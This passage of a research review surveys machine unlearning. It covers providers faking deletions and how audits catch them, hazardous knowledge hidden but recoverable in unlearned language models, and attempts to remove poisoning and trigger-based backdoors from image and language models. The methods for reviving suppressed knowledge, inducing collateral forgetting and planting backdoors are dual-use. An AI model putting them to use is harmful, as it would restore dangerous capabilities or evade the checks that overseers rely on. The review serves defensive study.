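With 30 queries, a user would accept the retraining attack as a real deletion at least 99.7% of the time, about as often as honest retraining. The forging attack would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the mismatch between consecutive steps in the forged records. It was below 0.001 for most steps, and they conclude that the attack passes with a tolerance of 0.001. But their definition of a valid record requires every step to pass, so an auditor who checked them all might reject the forged record. The provider can reduce the mismatch by training with smaller steps, but the original training then takes longer and may not produce a good model. An auditor can therefore catch forging by setting a strict tolerance.

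### How much the provider gains

A fake deletion helps the provider only if it saves computation or produces a better model than honest retraining. Zhang and colleagues measured the second benefit after deleting 10% of the training data. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as F1 scores, which measure accuracy with equal weight for every class.

| Model | Score on deleted data | Score on test data |
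|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Retraining attack, closest gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Retraining attack, most similar records | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Forging attack | 100.0 | 85.2 |

The forging attack preserved nearly everything, while the retraining attack preserved no more than honest retraining did. Membership inference on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.726 for the original model and 0.724 after forging, but 0.490 after honest retraining and 0.489 after the retraining attack, both slightly below chance. Zhang and colleagues present membership inference as another test that the retraining attack can evade, but the low AUC could equally mean that the model retained very little information about the deleted images.

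The one apparent exception is on MNIST. A table in the main text lists a score of 98.2 on deleted digits for the retraining attack and 96.4 for honest retraining, but the fuller table in the appendix lists 96.4 for the attack too.

The theoretical guarantee for the retraining attack does not resolve this. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared gradient over the full dataset, averaged over the training steps, is at most

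$$\frac{L(\theta_0) - L(\theta_T)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta \Lambda}{2}\left(G^2 + pB^2\right) + (1 - \eta\Lambda)\,p\,G B.$$

Here $G$ bounds the gradient of a single record, $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature of the loss, and $B$ bounds the difference between a substitute's gradient and that of the record it replaces. The first term shrinks as training continues, so the model ends up near an optimum for the full dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that the model still learns from the deleted data.

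But an honestly retrained model is also near such an optimum when the forget set is small. If its gradient on the retained 90% of the data is zero, its gradient on the full dataset is at most $0.1G$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the attack preserves more than honest retraining does.

The retraining attack was more useful when deletions were uneven. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided each class into five unequal parts and deleted one part from every class, so some classes lost much more data than others. On CIFAR-10, honest retraining scored 65.2 on test data, while the attack scored 76.5 with batches chosen by gradient and 67.3 with batches chosen by similarity of records. The score on the deleted data barely changed, from 24.3 with honest retraining to 25.9 with the gradient version of the attack. Some of the benefit may come from training more often on what remains of the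 depleted classes, which an honest provider could also do.

The retraining attack also took slightly longer than honest retraining, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the provider gains relatively little from it. This undercuts their broader conclusion that a dishonest provider can keep a more accurate model without extra computation. The forging attack comes closer to allowing that, but it is a serious threat only when the auditor allows some tolerance and the users have not marked their data. Zhang and colleagues did not test a provider that both forges the record and fine-tunes the model to remove the marks.

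### Cryptographic proofs of retraining

Cryptography can let an auditor check a deletion without repeating the training. The protocol in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* uses a SNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The provider publishes hashes of its dataset, model and list of deletions, then proves that it trained the model on that dataset and that the dataset does not contain the deleted record.

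The security theorem assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash or produce a valid proof of a false statement. Under these assumptions, a provider cannot prove that it deleted a record while that record is still in the dataset it has committed to.

This excludes the forging attack, since a SNARK doesn't allow mismatched steps, but not the retraining attack, in which every recorded step is genuine. *ZK-APEX* (2025) likewise objects that a provider could choose retained records whose gradients imitate those of the deleted data and still produce an apparently valid proof.

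This works only if the provider has some freedom in choosing its batches. After the provider has committed to the dataset, an auditor could remove that freedom by supplying a random seed that determines the batches. Training on the whole retain set at every step would also remove it, but that takes far too much computation for large datasets.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *zkUnlearner* to offer the first effective defences against the latest forging attacks. Their proofs use a set of bits to select which data contribute to the training, so a provider can prove that it has unlearned a single record, one feature of the data or an entire class. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the private data except that the claim is true.

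The main obstacle is computation, because a proof has to cover all the arithmetic in the training run. In December 2025, *ZK-APEX* still described proofs of full retraining as impractical. No one appears to have produced such a proof for a language model with billions of parameters. For comparison, the largest network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which involved no cryptography, was a ResNet-50 with roughly 25 million parameters.

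*ZK-APEX* avoids full retraining. It uses an approximate update to remove information about a chosen class from a model that someone has adapted to their own private data, and it proves that the update followed the stated algorithm. This kind of proof does not show that the algorithm removes the information.

### Trusted hardware

A provider could also run the deletion on a chip that protects the computation from the chip's owner. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme by Weng and colleagues that uses Intel SGX, which sets aside a protected area of the processor called an enclave. The enclave lets users confirm which program it ran, so they don't need a mathematical proof of every step.

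Using a hardware enclave should take much less computation than a SNARK, but users have to trust the chip maker and the security of the hardware. Enclaves are also difficult to apply to large models, because companies train these on many graphics processors at once, and an enclave in the main processor doesn't protect the work done on them.

Like a SNARK, the hardware guarantees only what the approved program covers. The retraining attack still works if the program lets the provider choose the batches. The program can prevent the provider from selecting substitutes for the deleted records by drawing the batches at random inside the enclave.

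### Tests that survive later changes to the model

Ordinary maintenance can interfere with a trigger test. If the provider fine-tunes the model or removes some of its parameters to make it smaller, the trigger may stop working even though the model still contains information from the user's data. A user who tests the model afterwards would wrongly conclude that the provider had deleted the data.

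Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, designed UnlearnGuard to work after such changes and without marked data. A trusted third party receives the model's parameters before and after the deletion and tries to reconstruct the user's image from each version. If it can recover the image only from the old model, it reports that the deletion took place.

The method relies on a mathematical result about certain neural networks trained to separate two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. If training continues for long enough, the direction of the parameters approaches that of a solution satisfying

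$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $f$ is the network's output. The parameters are then a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples. The third party searches for images and weights that reproduce this sum. After a successful deletion, the deleted image should no longer contribute to it.

Only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have positive weights, so the basic method can't recover the others. Xu and colleagues add a second stage that refines the recovered images so that more of them are recognisable. They also extend the method to more than two classes.

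The tests of UnlearnGuard used four small-image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. After individual images were deleted, only UnlearnGuard and the trigger test showed a clear change, while membership inference results and accuracy on the deleted images changed little. Its results also suggested that some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning had strengthened the traces of the images they were supposed to remove.

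The test puts privacy at risk because it is a reconstruction attack. A third party that can recover the user's image may be able to recover other people's as well. A failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is gone, since a better method might recover it. Tests of remaining knowledge in language models have a similar weakness.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, cite evidence that a model can pass one test and fail another. They warn that a provider could publish only the favourable results. It would therefore be safer for users or a regulator to choose the tests, ideally without telling the provider in advance which examples they will use.

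### Copies that no test can find

Sommer and colleagues limit their test to one model that the provider offers to users, and explicitly exclude data kept elsewhere. The provider may still have the user's photographs in a backup, use them in another model, or keep the old model for its own purposes. Cryptographic proofs have the same limit, since they can show that a record is missing from the declared dataset but not that the provider has no other dataset.

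A valid proof for one model is useless if the provider serves a different one. Zhang and colleagues assume that an auditor can confirm that the provider is using the model in the training record. The auditor would have to keep checking the live service, since the provider could switch models after an inspection.

Copies inside the declared dataset are also a problem, because a proof that identifies records by exact hashes would miss a cropped or resized version of a deleted photograph. That version could stay in the training data, perhaps because another user uploaded it. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical blocks, the builder can return a spare to one of them without changing the castle. A provider may lawfully keep another user's copy, but the model can still learn the same information from it.

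No calculation on a model can show that the provider has no hidden copy. A regulator would need access to the provider's storage and backups to look for one, and even a thorough search could miss a copy held somewhere else.

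## Knowledge that remains in unlearned language models

A provider can carry out a deletion honestly and still leave the information in the model. The risk is greatest when the aim is to remove a topic, such as how to attack computer networks, rather than a list of records. A developer can rarely list every web page, manual and forum post behind such knowledge, so there is usually no model retrained without those sources to compare with. Researchers instead judge success by which questions the model can still answer.

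### Benchmark scores as a measure of forgetting

The usual test for remaining knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues published its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They filtered out sensitive information before publication, so the score is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They also introduced RMU, the representation misdirection method, and reported that it lowered WMDP scores while preserving general abilities.

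In a typical experiment, a developer trains a model to unlearn documents on a hazardous topic while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other knowledge. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an ideal model would then score about 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing among four options, and keep its original score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. *GROM* (2026) describes WMDP as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed, not of whether memorised records have been removed.

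A broken model would also score about 25%. The table shows results from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which introduces NSRU, the method in the last row.

| Method | WMDP-cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.69% | 57.72% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.57% | 22.95% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 24.86% | 25.82% |
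| RMU | 26.57% | 22.95% |
| TRU | 27.48% | 35.86% |
| NSRU | 27.73% | 57.49% |

Gradient ascent and RMU have identical scores on both tests. This could happen if both models had collapsed into choosing the same letter every time. They look slightly better than NSRU by the WMDP score alone, but NSRU kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge.

The RMU result conflicts with the original claim that the method preserves general abilities. This may be partly because RMU's effect depends on the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU had no real effect on Qwen3-32B, but on the smaller Zephyr-7B it disrupted harmless neighbouring material as well as the hazardous text. *RA²* (2026) gives an example of such damage. An RMU model produced a garbled sentence about a group of people in 2019 when an elementary question about which blood cells carry oxygen followed biosecurity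 material.

Sometimes an unlearned model simply stops answering. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing selected internal signals lowered WMDP-cyber accuracy to 26.8%, but the model also returned empty responses to 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts.

### What 23 unlearned models still contained

An unlearned model can score badly on a test while still containing the answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for this in publicly available models that other developers had unlearned. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

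Press reports by Infobae and 凤凰网 (*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026) give the detailed figures from Shone and Dunlap's study, which tested 23 models on the 1,987 questions of WMDP-cyber. In the standard test, where a model picks A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

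If the knowledge were gone and the wording gave no clues, the correct answer would rank first only about a quarter of the time. But a correct answer may rank first because it sounds more natural than the wrong ones, so the ranking alone does not prove that a model knows a fact.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence. In several of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the lost answers then ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. A few dozen neurons are too few to hold all those facts, so the rest of the network must have held most of what the model needed to answer.

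### Noise and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap found two patterns in how the methods lower the score. A neuron in these models computes an activation $a_i(x)$ from the text $x$, and adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the model's internal signal $h$ in proportion to it:

$$h \leftarrow h + a_i(x)\,w_i$$

The methods with the best standard scores create something like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. On such text, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times as active as before, adding noise that disrupts the computation of the answer. On other text, such as a question about cooking, these neurons remain weak and almost nothing changes. Suppose the right answer normally leads by two points and these neurons shift the scores by 0.1. If they become 50 times as active, the shift grows to five points and can easily put a wrong answer first.

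For two such methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first only 32–47% of the time. This rose to 72–84% when Shone and Dunlap cancelled the main shift that unlearning had caused in the internal signal. The count of 14 may therefore be too low, because models like these don't meet the "most questions" criterion until that shift is cancelled.

With gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with TAR. These changes affect ordinary text as well as cybersecurity text.

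The noise pattern fits an earlier LessWrong post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which describes two mechanisms. The shallow one adds a large amount of noise to the model's internal signal, and the deeper one keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after that noise is removed. So RMU may do more than hide answers behind noise, although most of its effect is shallow.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about RMU and TAR, which withstood its prompts in tests of eight methods on three families of models. However, one prompt recovered 57.3% accuracy from a model unlearned with ELM. The paper also found little sign that models hid knowledge through the format of their answers. The results for TAR can be reconciled because a new prompt still has to pass through the layers that suppress the answer, so a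 model can withstand every prompt in a test and still keep the facts in its parameters. The hidden knowledge may therefore be hard to reach for someone who can only type questions.

Other methods offer less protection against prompts. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports on three models, each trained to unlearn a different concept using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. All three models passed a check of their ordinary answers. An automated prompt attack then succeeded 40% of the time on one concept, 80% on another and 0% on the third.

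### Why precise removal is difficult

Language models don't store knowledge of each topic in a separate place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that contributes the word "John" to answers about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove knowledge of the tool could also affect the answer about the Bible. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the answer, according to 凤凰网.

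The benchmark adds a further difficulty because it tests facts that may not appear in the documents a developer unlearns, known as the forget set. A method that removed only the facts in those documents would leave many test answers intact and score poorly, while one that adds noise to any cybersecurity text would score well. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap suspect real removal might score badly on today's tests, and that a trained model may be unable to forget facts missing from the forget set. They suggest separating hazardous knowledge during training.

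These experiments used public research models, so they do not show that a commercial product has this problem. They also did not test whether the remaining knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack. Recognising a correct answer is easier than writing one, and a real attack requires much more than answering exam questions. The neuron experiment is also a poor model of an attack, because anyone who can copy values from the original model already has that model.

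### Recovery after compression or further training

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's parameters. They split the supposedly removed facts into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the second group's facts, so the model must have kept them.

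Compressing an unlearned model, for example to run it on a laptop, can also undo much of the unlearning by accident. Quantisation, a form of compression, stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to four bits.

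Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied relearning in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They unlearned specific training images, the forget set, which let them compare the result with a model retrained without those images. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contained none of the unlearned images, brought it back to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. The recovery therefore came from traces of the forget set that the unlearning methods had not removed.

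The distance between a model's parameters before and after unlearning helped predict whether it would resist relearning. This fits the quantisation result and suggests why the problem is hard to avoid. A method that barely changes the parameters is less likely to damage other abilities, but it also leaves the model close to the original, which contained the knowledge to be removed. Siddiqui and colleagues propose methods that keep the unlearned model further from the original, and report that the resulting models resist relearning better.

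### Removing knowledge that nobody asked to remove

Shared representations can also make a deletion remove too much. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a "proxy" attack that exploits this. An attacker who wants the model to forget a particular company, demographic group or medical concept asks the provider to remove other entities whose internal representations overlap with the target's, without ever mentioning the target.

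A language model has to represent more things than it has internal dimensions, so some of them share directions. Researchers call this superposition. Two entities can overlap without being obviously related. In a simple linear picture, if their directions have a similarity of 0.9, an update that shifts one also shifts the other by nine-tenths as much.

Let $K(\theta, e)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well a model with parameters $\theta$ knows entity $e$. From the set $E$ of entities whose removal they may request, the attacker tries to choose a group $S$ that does the most damage to the target $t$:

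$$\max_{S \subseteq E,\; t \notin S} \; \big[K(\theta, t) - K(U(\theta, S), t)\big]$$

The attacker can't measure this damage in advance, so they choose proxies by estimating how much each one's representations overlap with the target's. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can examine the model directly. Otherwise, they use another model from the same family. Unlike the attacks with camouflage samples, this one needs no planted training data.

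The request is legitimate, and a later check confirms that the model has forgotten everything listed in it. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked in three knowledge domains and two model families, even when the attacker could only query the model. They also report that it left unrelated knowledge largely intact. Honest users could cause the same damage by accident. An attacker has fewer options when the provider checks who may request each removal, because the entities the attacker is allowed to have removed may not overlap with the target.

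Li and colleagues' defence, SAUP, does not refuse any legitimate request. Before unlearning, it compares the entities to be forgotten with a list the provider wants to protect and identifies which protected entities are at risk. After unlearning, it separates the overlapping representations and restores the protected knowledge while keeping the requested entities suppressed. They report that it recovers most of the damaged knowledge.

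However, the provider has to decide in advance what belongs on the list, and may leave out a small business or little-known person. The repair also needs testing against later fine-tuning, because in the image classifiers, further training on retained data was enough to bring deleted data back.

### Better training objectives

One response to these problems is to design more selective updates. Null-space methods look for a change $\Delta W$ to a layer's parameters $W$ that leaves its output on retained inputs $x$ the same:

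$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx \quad \text{whenever} \quad \Delta W x = 0.$$

A layer usually has many directions that ordinary inputs hardly use, and an unlearning update can change those without affecting general abilities. NSRU does this, which helps explain why it lost only 0.23 percentage points on MMLU in the WMDP-cyber test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* tested a related method, UUE, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat. UUE reduced WMDP scores further than RMU and preserved slightly more general knowledge, though less than the original models had.

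These results show that unlearning can do less damage to a model's other capabilities, but the null-space condition does not ensure that the hazardous facts are removed from the parameters. The reported WMDP gains were measured with a multiple-choice test, which a model can fail while its parameters still contain the answers.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to address both problems. They argue that many unlearning updates target general representations that a fact shares with other knowledge. Their method finds these shared components in activations and gradients and removes them before calculating the update, so that unlearning concentrates on what is specific to the fact. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, note that methods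 based on changing output probabilities can fail when someone fine-tunes the model on safe, unrelated data. A new unlearning objective should therefore have to pass a relearning test as well as the usual benchmarks.

### Training a new model on the unlearned one's answers

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. If the teacher is an unlearned model that no longer expresses the hazardous knowledge, a newly initialized student has little chance to learn it, because the student does not inherit the teacher's parameters, which may still contain the suppressed facts.

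Training a new student model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so UNDO starts from a copy of the unlearned model and adds noise to its parameters. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the useful abilities then takes more computation. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation as retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark.

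Even so, 60–80% of the compute for full retraining is a lot for a large model. The result also depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. In one arithmetic experiment with RMU, the first unlearning step worked poorly and the distilled model quickly relearned the skill. A commenter on *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post about the method, questioned how different this is from filtering. An RMU model produces noise when text looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise, so distilling it works much like using a classifier to remove harmful text. The objection is reasonable, but distillation can still be useful to a developer who already has a trained model and doesn't want to pretrain another.

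### Filtering the data before training

A model can't reveal facts it never learned, so developers can try to keep hazardous material out of its training data. In August 2025, Anthropic described experiments that filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the approach for models with public weights, where anyone can remove a refusal or an outside filter. EleutherAI and its collaborators trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without certain biological material. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of related text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their general abilities. This protection was much stronger than what unlearning gave in the studies of relearning, although someone with more data and computing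 power could train the models for longer.

Filtering limits what a model knows, but the filtered models could still use hazardous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example in a document or through a search tool.

Removing whole documents also discards useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead, and finds that this can shape a model's abilities at a reasonable cost without perfect labels. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a new hazard in a finished model would have to pretrain again. Defensive security teams may also need the knowledge that the filter removes.

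### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable modules

Instead of discarding hazardous data, a developer can try to store what the model learns from them separately. Anthropic's *selective gradient masking* (2025) sets aside some parameters, $\theta_h$, for this purpose. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only those parameters change:

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta \nabla_{\theta_h} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}}.$$

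The developer can later remove $\theta_h$ and keep the rest. Restoring the removed abilities took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning. The method also balanced removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general abilities better than data filtering did, especially when some labels were wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic presented modular pretraining, which lets a developer control a model's knowledge by switching modules on or off. A security company might use a version with the cybersecurity module, while the public version leaves it out. AE Studio (2026), which led the research with Anthropic, says that one modular model matched several separately trained models at every size tested. It also says that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the removed material, even when simulated attackers tried to restore it through further training.

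These claims come from a press release by a company with an interest in the method, and independent tests would make them more convincing. Removed modules also need protection, since someone who obtains one might be able to put it back. The developer must choose the categories before training, when it may not know which knowledge will later seem dangerous. If a person asks for her name to be removed from a finished model, there is unlikely to be a separate module for information about her.

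## Using unlearning to clean a poisoned model

A provider that discovers poisoned training data after releasing a model could use unlearning to repair the model without fully retraining it. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes an early test with image classifiers, in which an attacker had swapped some labels between pairs of classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Unlearning the wrong labels reduced the damage, but none of the methods tested removed it completely.

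A provider can try to repair a poisoned model in two ways. It can find the poisoned examples and treat them as a forget set. If the poison is a backdoor, the provider can instead work out the trigger and train the model to ignore it. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), defences often reconstruct the trigger using clean data.

### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the first approach under favourable conditions, with a provider that knew every poisoned example. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data was poisoned, in one of four ways:

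- Targeted poison makes the image classifier misread one chosen picture, like the poison samples in *Hidden Poison*.
- The backdoor in GPT-2 uses the word "Disney" as its trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues changed the labels of the 355 training reviews that contained it.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers the classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker finds parameters that perform badly, then designs images whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that point, so that training can settle there.
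- Gaussian poison adds random noise to images, or to the numbers that represent words. It hardly affects performance and serves only as a tracer.

Four of the eight unlearning methods use only the retain set. The provider continues training the whole network, does the same with added noise, continues training only the last three layers, or resets those layers and retrains them. The other four also use the forget set. One is gradient ascent, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for other data.

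Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation, which meant ten passes through the data for the ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this limit generous because a tenth of the training computation is still a lot for a large model.

### Results compared with retraining

No method matched retraining against every kind of poison. The table shows results for the ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images. The second column gives the share of Gaussian poisons that a test could detect while wrongly flagging 1% of fresh noise patterns, so 1% is ideal.

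| Method | Gaussian poisons detected | Accuracy, Gaussian poison | Accuracy, indiscriminate poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – | 81.7% |
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Last three layers from scratch | 2.6% | 88.8% | 49.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10.0% |
| Continued training with noise | 1.5% | 87.3% | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the poison | 1.0% (in theory) | 89.9% | 89.2% |

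Continued training repaired most of the damage from the indiscriminate poison but left the Gaussian poison as detectable as before. With 1,250 indiscriminate poisons, continued training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%. SCRUB reached 84.2% in the same test, which contradicts the paper's statement that SCRUB completely fails against this kind of poison.

The accuracy listed for retraining rises from 87.0% with two passes through the data to 89.2% with ten. If these figures come from short retrainings from scratch, retraining beat every approximate method for the same amount of computation.

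The methods that trained only on retained data generally kept ResNet-18 accurate but removed little or none of the targeted poison. Gradient ascent removed some of it but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. Success on one model did not carry over to the other. Gradient ascent brought no similar improvement on GPT-2, and resetting the last layers of the backdoored GPT-2 reduced its accuracy to zero.

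### Why the poison survives

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned data move the parameters further than ordinary data do, so a short update cannot move them all the way back. In a test with logistic regression, removing 384 poisoned examples changed the parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

The other is that clean data may contain no information about how to undo the change. In least-squares regression, the gradient on the clean examples is, up to a constant,

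$$\sum_i (x_i^\top\theta - y_i)\,x_i,$$

which is always a combination of the clean inputs $x_i$. Suppose the poison has shifted the parameters by $v$, and $x_i^\top v = 0$ for every clean input. The shift then changes no prediction on clean data, and the gradient does nothing to reverse it.

Suppose the second feature of every clean input is zero, and the poison has moved the second parameter from 0 to 5. Continued training leaves it at 5, so any input with a non-zero second feature, such as one containing a trigger, still gets a distorted answer. If the model were retrained from zero without the poison, that parameter would stay at 0.

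Pawelczyk and colleagues found this pattern in a linear regression on synthetic data, where the clean-data gradient was nearly perpendicular to the direction needed to remove the poison. This could explain why training on retained data fails, but not why methods that also use the poisoned examples fall short. The regression also used indiscriminate poison, which continued training handled fairly well in the ResNet-18. The explanation is plausible for backdoors and targeted poison, but these experiments do not establish it for deep networks.

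### When the provider has found only some of the poison

A provider will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024), an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the effect even when the provider knew 80% of the manipulated examples. With 50,000 training images, that would leave 100 poisoned images in the retain set, and the retrained model would learn the trigger from them. Retraining is therefore the wrong target for approximate unlearning methods when the forget set is incomplete, because a method that matched it perfectly would reproduce the backdoor.

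SSD does not try to imitate retraining. Let $F_i$ be the importance of parameter $i$ for the forget set and $R_i$ its importance for the other data, both estimated from squared gradients. SSD applies

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\lambda\frac{R_i}{F_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_i > \alpha R_i,$$

where $\alpha$ determines which parameters shrink and $\lambda$ determines by how much. With $\lambda = 1$, a selected parameter that is 20 times as important for the known poison shrinks to a twentieth of its value.

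In a BadNet attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to images and relabels them. Goel and colleagues found that SSD could remove the resulting backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated data was known. This probably works because all the poisoned images share a trigger, so the parameters that respond to it in the known examples also respond to it in the others. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made SSD less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

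Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed against their poisons even with the complete list. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. SSD may also have failed because Gaussian poison adds different noise to every image, so there is no common trigger to suppress.

### Training a model to ignore a known trigger

Gradient ascent can fail in a way that many tests miss, by redirecting a backdoor to another class. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain this with the gradient of the loss. Let $z_k$ be the model's raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability it gives that class. If $y^*$ is the attacker's class, gradient ascent pushes the scores in the directions

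$$\Delta z_{y^*} \propto p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \Delta z_k \propto p_k \quad (k \ne y^*).$$

Gradient ascent makes the attacker's class less likely, and the class already in second place gains the most. Suppose the model gives a sports article with the trigger probabilities of 90% for "world news", 7% for "business", 2% for "sport" and 1% for "science". Gradient ascent raises the score for "business" faster than the score for "sport", so the trigger may now make the model answer "business". Counting only "world news" answers would then wrongly suggest that the backdoor was gone.

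Their method, TICU, trains the model to respond in the same way to a text $x$ and a copy $x^t$ with the trigger added. It minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
L ={}& \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)) + \mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big] \\
&+ \lambda_2\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean text. The terms with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ penalise differences between the two texts in the model's output probabilities $f$ and internal representations $h$. The last term keeps the parameters close to those of the poisoned model, $\theta_0$, to preserve its other abilities.

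The provider needs clean, labelled text and a good estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used a tool that looks for small, tight clusters in the model's representations of the training data, then searched the flagged examples for unusually common words, phrases or sentence structures. They did not measure how accurately the tool found the poison, so the effect of a wrong guess is unknown.

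They tested TICU in 45 combinations of five language models, three datasets and three backdoor attacks. They mainly measured the gap between its accuracy on triggered texts and that of a retrained model. TICU had a smaller gap than the strongest rival in 30 cases, but some of these wins mean little. With Mistral 7B on news articles, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, TICU's gap was 31.7 percentage points and its rival's was 32.6. On the older measure, how often the trigger produces the attacker's class, TICU did better in only 17 of the 45 cases.

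In one of the paper's main examples, which tested Llama 2 on film reviews, TICU left a gap of 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for negative preference optimization. But the results for negative preference optimization had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. Chapagain and colleagues also acknowledge that TICU does not guarantee deletion. A model can learn to ignore a trigger and still retain other information from the poisoned texts.

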